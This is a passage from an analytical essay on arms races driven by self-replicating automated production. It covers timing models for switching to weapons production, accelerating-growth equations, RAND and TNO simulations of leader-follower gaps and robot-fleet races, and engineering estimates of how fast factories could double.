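The plan that yields the most weapons on the chosen day leaves the state with none for most of the time before it. When the state switches to making weapons, a rival with a constant burden of 17 per cent already has 28 units, and the state takes about six weeks to overtake it. If the rival can watch the factories, it has a strong reason to attack before then. The factories are the natural target, because destroying one machine on the first day leaves the state with 377 fewer weapons on the chosen day.

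The state can, however, get some protection without giving up much. If it puts 2 per cent of its output into weapons until the switch, it has about 7 units by then and still ends with 341, a loss of less than a tenth. Seven units would not match a rival's 28, but they might be enough to inflict serious losses on an attacker.

A state deciding when to switch from copying machines to making weapons also has to consider when its rival will switch. Suppose two states have equal machinery and one switches a month before the other. After three months, the first state has 1.4 times as many weapons. After a year it is only 3 per cent ahead, and at about 18 months the second state overtakes it, having spent an extra month copying machines. Switching first therefore helps most if the state intends to attack soon.

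In reality the date of the war is unknown, and maximising the average arsenal then leads to an absurd plan. If there is a 10 per cent chance of war each year, a new machine makes 6.9 weapons in the ten years of peace that remain on average. This is better than making one weapon today, and the same is true every year. A government that cared only about the average would therefore keep building machines and have no weapons when war came.

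Biologists have studied a better version of the problem in annual bee colonies, which cannot know when the season will end. A colony first raises workers, who help raise more workers, and later switches to raising the males and young queens that carry its line into the next year. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) scored each strategy by the geometric mean of its results over many years, so a single year with no offspring reduced the score to zero. It found that the more season length varied, the earlier a colony should switch. An abrupt switch remained the best plan at realistic levels of uncertainty. Raising workers and offspring at the same time was best only when the uncertainty was extreme, and how extreme depended heavily on the assumed distribution of season lengths.

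The same scoring suits a state for which being caught unarmed would be disastrous. In the example, suppose that war is equally likely to come in year 9 or year 11, and that the state can switch only once. It should then switch just under two years before the average date, about six months earlier than if it knew that war would come in year 10. If the possible dates are years 8 and 12, it should switch more than a year and four months earlier than if it knew. The analogy fails in one important respect, because winter does not come sooner when a colony has no queens ready, whereas a rival may time a war precisely because the other side is still building machines.

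### Growth that speeds up

In all these examples the doubling time is constant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger. The ratio between two economies on the same growth path then increases instead of staying fixed.

The simplest equation of this kind is dY/dt = kY², where Y is output and k is a constant that has nothing to do with Richardson's reaction coefficient. An economy twice as large then grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution is a hyperbola:

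Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and output would become infinite at time 1/(kY₀). The equation stops being realistic long before then. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) recounts this result and notes that the population was still finite a month before that date.

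Under this equation, 1/Y falls at the same constant rate, k, in every country, so the difference between the follower's 1/Y and the leader's never changes, even as both shrink towards zero. If the follower's Y starts at 1 and the leader's at 1.01, the difference is 0.0099. By the time the follower has grown fifty-fold, its 1/Y is 0.0200 and the leader's is 0.0101, so the leader's Y is almost twice the follower's.

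| Follower's growth since the start | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| none | 1.01 |
| 10-fold | 1.11 |
| 50-fold | 1.98 |
| 90-fold | 9.2 |
| 100-fold | 101 |

The lead can also be measured in time. If the follower's first doubling takes a year, a 1 per cent lead is a lead of about a week. The follower stays a week behind throughout, but a week contains more and more growth as the doubling time shortens. The head-start formula, 2^(d/T), still gives the leader's approximate advantage at any moment, where d is the lag and T is the current doubling time. Gubrud's calculation is the special case in which the lag is one generation and T is constant.

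### What acceleration requires

Copying machines is not enough to make growth accelerate, because the machines also have to get better. Erdil and Besiroglu give an exact condition. In their model output is Y = AK^β, where A now stands for technology, and investment in research improves technology with a difficulty that grows as the easier ideas run out. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Here λ measures how far extra research spending speeds up discovery, φ (unrelated to Chakraborty's φ) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and β measures how far output rises with capital. From American data, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68 for λ/φ + β to exceed one. While production requires human labour, which can't be manufactured, β is only about 0.3 and the sum is well below one. If machines replace labour entirely, β can approach one and the condition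 is easily met. If land, energy or some other fixed input accounts for more than about a third of production, the condition fails again. Erdil and Besiroglu consider such bottlenecks a good reason for doubt, but complain that people who cite them rarely say how much growth they would still allow.

How strongly growth accelerates matters as much as whether it accelerates. In the simple hyperbolic model, output grows at a rate proportional to its square, an exponent of 2. Li and colleagues use published estimates for AI software, where better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the exponent is about 1.39. With that exponent, a 1 per cent lead grows to only 5 per cent by the time the follower has grown fifty-fold. The follower would have to grow about 38,000-fold before the leader was twice the follower's size. Factories could have a different exponent from software, but there is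 no particular reason to expect it to be as high as 2.

Each cycle of feedback also takes time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that output can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks quickly towards zero. Hall had imagined a series of replicators like this, which he called "Zeno's Factory". Each design copies itself twice as fast as the last and soon builds its successor, so the steps take about 100 hours, then 50, then 25, and the whole series fits into a week and a half. Hall expected the series to break down when supplies of materials, energy and instructions could no longer keep up. It would also need all the designs to be ready almost at once.

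If each round of feedback has a minimum length, the lead still widens, but much more slowly. Suppose that in every round each economy adds the square of its size. An economy that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A rival that starts at 1.01 is only 20 per cent ahead after five rounds. In the continuous equation, its lead would have become infinite by the time the follower had grown 101-fold. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay in the feedback removes the infinity from their equation, although growth still speeds up.

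Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while the loop was getting shorter, settle into a faster but steady exponential once it could get no shorter, and finally flatten out. A lead would then widen only during the acceleration and stay the same size through the steady phase. Its size in that phase depends on the lag and the shortest doubling time. If the doubling time falls to a month, a week's lag gives an advantage of 17 per cent and a year's lag gives one of 4,096 to one. Acceleration therefore makes a substantial head start overwhelming but adds little to a lead of a few days, unless doubling times also fall to days.

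Governments might not know for some time which kind of growth was under way. Ord warns that no record of growth over a limited period can show whether a process is heading for infinity. Even distinguishing acceleration from steady growth with 95 per cent accuracy takes about 29 improvements of 10 per cent each, according to the formula of Li and colleagues. Capability has by then grown nearly sixteenfold. That estimate assumes an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows what acceleration would look like. A spy service would see much less, so a follower might have to decide whether a 1 per cent gap was dangerous before it had enough evidence to know.

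### When resources run out

A resource ceiling makes any growth advantage temporary. Suppose two states each have enough ore and energy for 1,000 units of machinery, growth slows as they approach this limit, and one state starts a year before the other. After the later state has been growing for five years, the leader has 1.9 times as many machines. After ten years it has 1.3 times as many, and after fifteen the difference is under 2 per cent. If both give the same share of output to arms, the leader keeps a surplus of weapons equal to about one year's production at full capacity, but this surplus matters less as both arsenals grow.

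A ceiling on growth also makes the advantage of faster doubling temporary. If growth stops at a thousandfold increase, a state that doubles every 11 months reaches that limit about ten months before one that doubles every 12. The lead is even shorter under hyperbolic growth. If the two economies that began 1 per cent apart can grow only to 60 times the follower's starting size, the leader is 1.6 times as large as the follower when it reaches that limit, and the follower catches up a week later.

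The military burden, by contrast, matters again at the ceiling. The only useful reinvestment there is replacing worn-out machines, so building weapons no longer slows growth. A state that arms at 4 per cent builds twice as many weapons each year as one that arms at 2, without reducing its later output. The ceiling also changes the best time to switch. With resources for only 100 units of machinery, the state that expects war in year 10 should turn to weapons after about 6.6 years, when it can expand no further. It ends with about 233 units of weapons, compared with 377 without the ceiling, but starts building its arsenal nearly two years sooner.

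Once technology reaches its limits, the balance between the sides depends on the resources each controls. Forethought therefore expects laggards to catch up unless the leader has used its temporary advantage to take new resources, especially in space. Gubrud also expected a scramble for resources, with each side trying to seize more matter from the oceans and space once its own supplies ran low.

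## Simulations of leaders and followers

In the growth models described so far, neither economy affects the other. A real follower narrows the gap by copying the leader's technology, hiring its engineers and buying its machines. But the leader may earn enough from its early start to pay for the next advance, which widens the gap. Sytsma's study for RAND combines both processes in one model and runs it thousands of times. Two earlier Dutch studies did something similar for fleets of military robots.

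### Three gaps

Sytsma's leader and follower can be countries or blocs. Both have AI that can do any job a person can, so neither runs short of labour. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies rather than their sizes. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means two to one and 4.6 means a hundred to one.

Δx is the gap in the quality of technology. Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much productive work AI does. Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply. They change as follows:

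dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The letters are Sytsma's, and some of them stood for other things in the growth models. The head start consists of φ, ξ and ψ, which last for some months and then fade. Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. The follower catches up if λ is negative, while a larger gap grows faster if λ is positive. β is learning by doing, in which AI that does more work generates more experience for improving it. ρ is the extra deployment that better technology attracts, and μ is the extra hardware that a higher income pays for. The term with τ holds back the leader's deployment when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. Δy is the income gap, which equals Δx + Δz if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful.

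In Sytsma's example of catch-up, λx = −0.14, so the logarithm of the technology ratio halves about every five years. If nothing else affects the ratio, a four-to-one lead shrinks to two to one after five years, 1.4 to one after ten and 1.2 to one after fifteen.

Catch-up at this speed would stop the gap from widening indefinitely even if one state had a permanent growth advantage. For the two states whose machines double every 12 and every 15 months, the ratio would level off at about 2.7 to one instead of reaching sixteen to one after twenty years.

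### How a lead can compound

In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. The model represents this by a positive λx, which makes any lead grow. But a lead can also grow when λx is negative and technology leaks to the follower. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a feedback loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology is used more widely. The right side reflects how fast the follower catches up in both use and technology. Suppose that λx and λz are both −0.14, and β and ρ are both 0.3. Catch-up alone would close 13 per cent of each gap every year, but the loop is more than twice as strong, so the income gap grows at a rate of 16 per cent a year. This gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's, so each time the gap doubles, the ratio is squared.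 Even without an intelligence explosion, a lead of two to one becomes a hundred to one in about 12 years.

A hardware shortage might seem to prevent this, because the leader cannot use AI that it has no chips to run. When hardware is scarce, the condition for the gap to grow becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The leader's higher income now buys more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. The follower needs hardware too but has less to spend on it. Sytsma calculates that if the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's and it invested a tenth of that income in hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

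Whether this loop is strong enough depends on μ. Sytsma's range for it, 0.003 to 0.1, corresponds to putting between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year into AI hardware. The following table continues the worked example, with λh also at −0.14, and shows the long-run behaviour of the gap:

| Hardware | μ | The gap, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Always plentiful | any value | doubles every 4.3 years |
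| Scarce | 0.03 | halves every 24 years |
| Scarce | 0.05 | doubles every 69 years |
| Scarce | 0.10 | doubles every 7.7 years |

The follower does better with scarce hardware than with plentiful hardware in every row. Scarcity becomes a barrier protecting the leader only if the leader reinvests heavily, so a chip shortage does not guarantee that the follower will catch up. "Scarce" has an unusual meaning here, because the model's constraint depends on the gaps and not on the amount of hardware either side has. If chips were equally short on both sides, the constraint would not bind.

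The hardware loop is the part of the model closest to machines that build machines. If machines multiply without improving (β = 0) and technology diffuses, the gap closes for practically every value of μ and λh that Sytsma tries. Reinvestment widens the ratio only if it also improves the machines, as in the growth models.

Slow investment does not change these thresholds. If hardware is plentiful, the income gap takes longer to open. One of the several parts of Sytsma's test for scarce hardware is the same inequality as before. Sytsma also works out a version in which AI replaces people only imperfectly. A lead can still compound, but greater deployment adds less to income while human work remains important.

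### Why half the runs reached a hundredfold gap

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely:

| Coefficient | Range |
|---|---|
| λx, technology's effect on its own gap | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh, the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β, learning by doing | 0 to 1 |
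| ρ, deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ, hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ and ψ, the head start | 0 to 1 each |

The range for λz is based partly on the spread of smartphones, and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip plants and data centres. There is no precedent for β and ρ, which Sytsma calls speculative. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow, which gave eight settings and 4,000 runs of 20 years each.

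The follower caught up in only about a fifth of the runs. The share that reached a hundredfold income gap ranged from 38.8 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62.0 per cent, with a 24-month head start and fast investment. In runs where the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. The length of the head start barely affected how many runs diverged, so in a model of this kind a smaller lead delays a large gap but does not prevent it.

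The overall figure of one half mostly reflects how much of the λx range Sytsma placed above zero, so these shares are not probabilities. λx is positive in five-eighths of its range, and a positive λx guarantees divergence whatever the other coefficients are, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were bound to diverge. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Technology diffused to the follower in the other 1,500 or so. More than half of those converged, and only 82 (5 to 6 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap.

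Of those 82 runs, 80 got there through the hardware loop and two through learning and deployment alone. The second route is rare because hardware usually limits how far deployment can grow.

The top of the λx range also rests on a doubtful step. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, supposes that automated research would make it progress four times as fast, and treats one-eighth of the extra speed as a lasting difference between the blocs. This makes the leader's growth rate exceed the follower's by about 0.5 a year. The model, however, uses that figure as the rate at which the gap grows in proportion to its own size. The gap widens equally fast under both readings only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model's gap widens faster than the estimate implies. Sytsma does note that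 if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite.

If two economies start at the same size, one must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other to be a hundred times as large after 20 years. A separate growth simulation by RAND produced a much smaller gap. In it, economies that embrace AI agents were nearly four times as large by 2045 as economies that limit AI to tools.

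In a shorter account of the study, Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene when the gap was fivefold. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and construction of new infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of third countries through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20:

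| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Starting denial sooner helped most when there was an explosion, in which case early strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time.

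Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. That conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one. In runs without one, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and tripling the policy's strength at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

The poor results against explosions also depend on the size of the policies Sytsma chose. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so most explosions continue. Other assumptions favor the follower, since intervention costs nothing, always takes effect and provokes no response. In practice, a country with a fifth of its rival's income might struggle to cut off that rival's chip supply.

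### A race between robot fleets

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research organisation TNO, simulated armed forces instead of incomes. It built on a 1980s computer version of Richardson's equations for the American and Soviet nuclear build-up. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) presented the work to a NATO audience with slightly different figures.

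One state is a hegemon, with 1,000 to 5,000 autonomous robots such as drones and unmanned vehicles. The other is a rising state, with 100 to 1,500 robots and a smaller economy that usually grows faster. Each estimates the other's fleet, with errors of up to a quarter, and orders enough robots to keep a desired margin of superiority. A state wants a larger margin if its rival's robots are more sophisticated or more autonomous, or if the rival has more personnel and other weapons. Authorisation and procurement delay the orders, and both states retire old robots.

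The hegemon needs between 0.5 and 10 human operators per robot, and the rising state needs between 0.01 and 2. The difference represents the hegemon's stricter standards of human control. Operators' training and pay come out of the defence budget, so the rising state can usually buy more robots for the same money.

Wilmes and van Waas simulated 30 years under each of 5,000 combinations of assumptions. They counted a run as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent within five years, and about 40 per cent of runs met this test. Races typically began when the rising state saw itself as far behind and invested to catch up. They intensified when the rising state's robots approached or overtook the hegemon's in quality. It could improve its fleet faster than the hegemon because it had fewer old robots to replace.

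The winner was the state with the stronger fleet at the end, measured as the number of robots multiplied by their average effectiveness. The hegemon won half the runs without a race but only 26 per cent of the races. Wilmes and van Waas then tried several policies:

| Policy | Runs with a race | Hegemon's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | won 26% of races |
| Both cap autonomy, so that a human must approve each action | 29% | won 12% of races |
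| Hegemon obstructs the rising state | 10% | won 87% of races |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | won 97% of all runs |

The cap on autonomy hurt the hegemon because it left the two states to compete in numbers, where the rising state's lower staffing needs gave it an advantage. Obstruction meant cutting off the rival's funding, components and skilled scientists. In the thesis, blocking funds alone reduced the share of runs with races to 14 per cent, while blocking components and scientists alone reduced it only to 35 per cent. In this model, chips and sensors affect the quality of the robots but do not limit how many a state can build. In an automated industry that imports its chips, the supply would limit both quality and number, so export controls might have a larger effect.

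The high success rate of obstruction follows almost directly from the assumptions that the hegemon acts when its rival draws level and that its measures always work and have no cost. The staffing requirements are also estimates, and they largely explain why the rising state wins so often.

A more serious weakness is the size of the simulated budgets. Wilmes found that in about two-thirds of the races at least one state spent more than 46 per cent of its GDP on defence. Without those runs, races occurred in little more than a tenth of all runs.

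Races were more common when both states reacted quickly, and Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could help by easing tensions. But in Faria and Martynyuk's delay equations, slow reactions are dangerous. The definition of a race explains part of the difference, because a state that takes ten years to double its spending may never raise it by 50 per cent within five years, even if it ends up with the same fleet as a state that reacts faster.

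### Richardson's inequality with different variables

Sytsma's condition for plentiful hardware has the same form as Richardson's condition for a runaway race, kl > ab. β and ρ take the place of Richardson's reaction coefficients, k and l, and the two catch-up rates take the place of his fatigue coefficients, a and b. But Richardson's variables are the arsenals of two rivals, whose total can grow without limit when the inequality holds, even as similar states approach parity. Sytsma's variables are two parts of one side's lead, so the inequality instead makes the ratio between the sides grow without limit. The model tracks only gaps, so the two sides' total could be growing or shrinking.

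Sytsma's follower copies the leader at a fixed proportional rate. Unlike Richardson's weaker state, it makes no extra effort out of fear, except where Sytsma adds an intervention by hand. A frightened government might devote far more of its economy to catching up, so the model may overstate how easily a lead compounds. The model could also understate the danger, because a leader might deliberately restrict diffusion.

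Under the RAND model's equations, a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, even when hardware is scarce. These mathematical results hold whatever ranges Sytsma chose for the random draws, but the frequencies of the simulated outcomes depend on those ranges. The TNO results also depend on the ranges chosen. The TNO model is useful for tracing how a rule such as a cap on autonomy can reduce racing and still harm the side that wanted it. It cannot show the effect of self-replicating production, because GDP and technology grow at preset rates and a larger robot fleet never produces more robots.

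Neither simulation includes a war. Chakraborty's growth model does, but it assumes a loss of capital to enemy action that does not depend on how many weapons either side has built. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) examines whether military robots make leaders more willing to use force, which these models also leave out. It offers a framework for studying that decision and describes the effect of unmanned weapons on it as still unclear.

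At a fivefold income gap, a follower that spends 10 per cent of its income on arms can match a leader that spends 2 per cent. At a hundredfold gap, the leader could match the follower's entire income by spending 1 per cent of its own on arms. In the worked example with plentiful hardware, the gap takes about six and a half years to grow from fivefold to a hundredfold. During that time the follower could spend a larger share of its income on arms, attack the leader's factories or look for allies, but Sytsma's model includes none of these choices.

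## Engineering estimates of how fast factories could copy themselves

How long a follower has to respond depends mostly on how fast the leader's factories can double. Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time in two ways, one from national accounts and one from the price of a humanoid robot. Both estimates assume present-day machines and materials, and cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

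### From the value of a factory

The first method compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. If a billion-dollar factory adds a billion dollars of value a year, all of it in the form of new factory equipment, the stock can double in a year:

doubling time = value of the capital / value added per year

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives about two years.

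Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. They treat construction time as a small correction because, although complex factories often take more than a year to build, ambitious firms have built them faster. The calculation also leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing new capital, but they expect automated factories to make up for this by running day and night. Their largest adjustment is for better management by AI, which they think could make factories two to four times as productive. This brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

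That factor rests on Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of what AI could achieve by directing human workers. The best manual workers produce about twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Multiplying the two gives a sixfold gain, which they thought too optimistic when new plants must be built quickly. They estimate that if many office workers also moved into manual jobs, physical output could rise about tenfold before robots replaced anyone. A state could therefore greatly expand its arms production without self-replication, but only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

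However, the method also leaves something out that makes the doubling time look too short. A new machine needs ore, electricity and transport, and the $5.4 trillion does not include the capital in those industries. If manufacturing accounts for 70 per cent of a machine's value, and the mines, power stations and railways behind the rest need five dollars of capital for every dollar of value they add in a year, the doubling time before adjustments rises from two years to about three.

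### From the price of a robot

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn enough to buy another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it is also twice as productive as the average worker, so its labour is worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

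The assumed price still looks reasonable. According to Gasgoo, the Chinese firm UBTECH earned 590 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or roughly $96,000 each. But humanoids are still far from having the assumed ability. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an International Federation of Robotics press release on LiveNews.co.nz, describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator.

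Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short even for a fully capable robot, because the $100,000 covers only a small part of the plant that made it. If firms normally spread the cost of a plant over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year has to pay for its plants ten times as fast. It is possible to solve for a doubling time that is consistent with this. If c is the plant's share of the robot's price, and T is the doubling time in years, then

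T = 0.42 × (1 − c + 10c/T)

The estimated time for a factory to copy itself is 1.1 years if the plant accounts for 20 per cent of the price, 1.6 years at 50 per cent and 2.0 years at 100 per cent.

Building in a hurry also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building one within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then suggest that AI could halve this by replacing the human thinking that goes into making a robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first. The two methods agree, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same assumptions about how good AI will be.

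The longer figure of "a few years" comes at the end of the same appendix, where Davidson and Hadshar mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But those industries hired workers and bought from existing suppliers, so their growth is poor evidence of how fast an economy could copy itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a wider range, from a few years down to months. For the slow end, they assume that automated factories could double in two years if all of them made more factories, but that only three-quarters do, so the stock grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles in about two and a half. For the fast end, they assume that a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in under six months.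 This is nearly the same calculation as the one behind Davidson and Hadshar's five months, but it leaves out their correction for new plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect outside investors to speed up early growth, though they accept that growth would then be limited by how fast factories can build robots.

### Construction time

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the time needed to build a power station or an advanced factory at one to three years, leaving out delays over permits. Their fastest example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took ten months. Construction time slows growth because an unfinished plant produces nothing. If capital produces a fraction r of its own value each year and new plants take L years to build, the growth rate g satisfies

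g = r × e^(−gL)

For American manufacturing, r is 0.48. The table gives the doubling time in years when all output goes into new capital and nothing wears out.

| Productivity gain from AI | No construction time | One year to build | Two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Twofold | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Fourfold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If plants could be built instantly, continuous reinvestment would shorten the original two-year estimate to 1.4 years, because new machines start contributing before the stock has doubled. If plants take a year to build, the estimate returns to two years. For the stock to double in one year, AI would have to make factories nearly three times as productive with a one-year construction time, and nearly six times as productive with a two-year one. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of a year is therefore possible on their assumptions only if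 construction is quick by present standards.

### Why growth might speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. A learning curve describes how a product's cost falls each time its total production doubles. Each halving of a robot's cost would double the growth rate.

They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates for other industries. Hardware takes between 1 and 2.5 doublings of production to halve its cost, energy technology between 2 and 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. Computer chips took only 0.2, which they regard as an outlier. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Solar panels fit this range. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more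 than 100,000-fold, so the price has halved about once for every 2.2 doublings of capacity.

Starting from a one-year doubling time, the effect is large:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow a thousandfold | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours |

The last row cannot describe real factories, and the middle rows are doubtful too. Historical learning curves come from industries that took years to double, which gave engineers time to test improvements. If production doubles in five weeks, engineers may not have time to learn from one generation of machines before the next is finished. Learning curves also depend on the total an industry has ever made. Few humanoid robots have been built, so their total can double quickly at first, but steelmakers have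 been producing for more than a century and would have to make far more steel to double theirs. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of capital could have a worse learning curve than robots and hold back the rest.

They also extended the curve to the largest number of robots that the Earth could power. If robots used 5 per cent of incoming sunlight and needed 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 10^14 of them, about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. At that number, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on a cautious learning curve and to less than a second on the most aggressive one.

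Davidson and Hadshar use biology to set a more sensible limit. Fruit flies take a week to grow from egg to adult and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions their numbers can double in days. Rat numbers take about six weeks to double. They therefore take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on how fast an automated economy could grow.

Biology suggests that some kind of machinery can reach such speeds. It is weaker evidence that nothing could be faster, and it gives little reason to expect steelworks to be as fast. A laboratory fly gets its sugar and yeast ready-made, builds itself from soft materials at room temperature, and doesn't have to smelt metal or etch chips. An arms industry could match the fly only with technology very different from today's.

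### Energy, chips and copper

A solar-powered factory system can grow no faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. Bhandari and colleagues reviewed published estimates in 2015 and found that panels took an average of 1.0 to 4.1 years, depending on the type, to generate the energy used to make them. If panels take one year and all their power goes into making new ones, capacity doubles in about eight months. If half the power has to run mines, smelters and assembly lines, doubling takes about 17 months. With the same half diverted and panels that take four years, it takes five and a half years.

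Existing power stations could supply the first few doublings, so the energy payback limit need not apply at the start. Physics also allows faster growth on solar energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double its mass in under 48 hours. But for a system built with today's solar panels, energy payback alone makes a doubling time of a few months unlikely.

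A robot industry might be unable to make chips and precision parts at all. While the industry is small, it can get chips by outbidding the makers of phones and cars. If robots use 1 per cent of the world's suitable chips, their number can double six or seven times this way before chip production limits their growth. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Davidson and Hadshar's first method values a chip plant by its price and output, like any other capital, but no amount of money could buy a second supplier of those machines at short notice.

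MacAskill and Moorhouse examine copper more closely than any other mineral. They calculate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold 6.6 billion. They reply that ordinary rock contains vastly more, but it is only 0.006 per cent copper, so each ton of metal would mean processing nearly 17,000 tons of rock. The known and estimated deposits would allow roughly a thirtyfold increase in energy use, or about five doublings, which is the more relevant figure for an arms race. How fast companies can open mines will probably matter well before the copper runs out.

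Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resources would be the bottleneck, though they consider the question important for further research. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or improved mining. They add that the human body shows that very capable machinery can be made of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. The historical argument is weaker for an economy that doubles every year, because it would have only months to find substitutes and open new mines, while the world economy has taken decades to double.

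### When one input lags

Suppose machinery accounts for 90 per cent of the inputs to production and would double every year on its own. The other 10 per cent, perhaps chips or refined minerals, doubles only every five years. How fast production grows then depends on how easily machinery can replace the slow input and how much spare supply of that input there is at the start.

If replacement is fairly easy, output can be written as K^0.9 × Z^0.1, where K is machinery and Z is the slow input. Each new machine then adds a little less than the one before, and the doubling time of machinery after t years is

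5 − 4 × 2^(−t/50)

The doubling time rises from one year at the start to about a year and a half after ten years and two years after twenty. In the very long run it reaches five years, the doubling time of the slow input.

If replacement is impossible, as when every robot needs one particular chip, the slow input sets the pace as soon as the surplus is gone. The table shows how many times the stock of usable machinery has multiplied:

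| Case | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No slow input | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Slow input, fairly easy to replace | 260 | 14,000 |
| Irreplaceable, with ten times the initial need available | 40 | 160 |
| Irreplaceable, with no surplus | 4 | 16 |

A slow input that makes up a tenth of production can therefore slow growth moderately or almost stop it. Estimates based on money, such as Davidson and Hadshar's, cannot distinguish these cases, because a part's price is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. An automated economy would direct much of its effort at the slowest input, which might shorten that five-year doubling time. If two rivals share the same bottleneck, the whole race slows down, but if only one of them makes the scarce part, that state also gains a speed advantage.

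### Robot production in late 2026

The number of industrial robots is still growing slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the stock grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate it doubles in eight years, slower than the six-year doubling that Davidson and Hadshar cited. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots during the year, and the growth of the stock implies that nearly a third of these replaced old ones. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robots had worn out by then, the stock would be only about 8 million.

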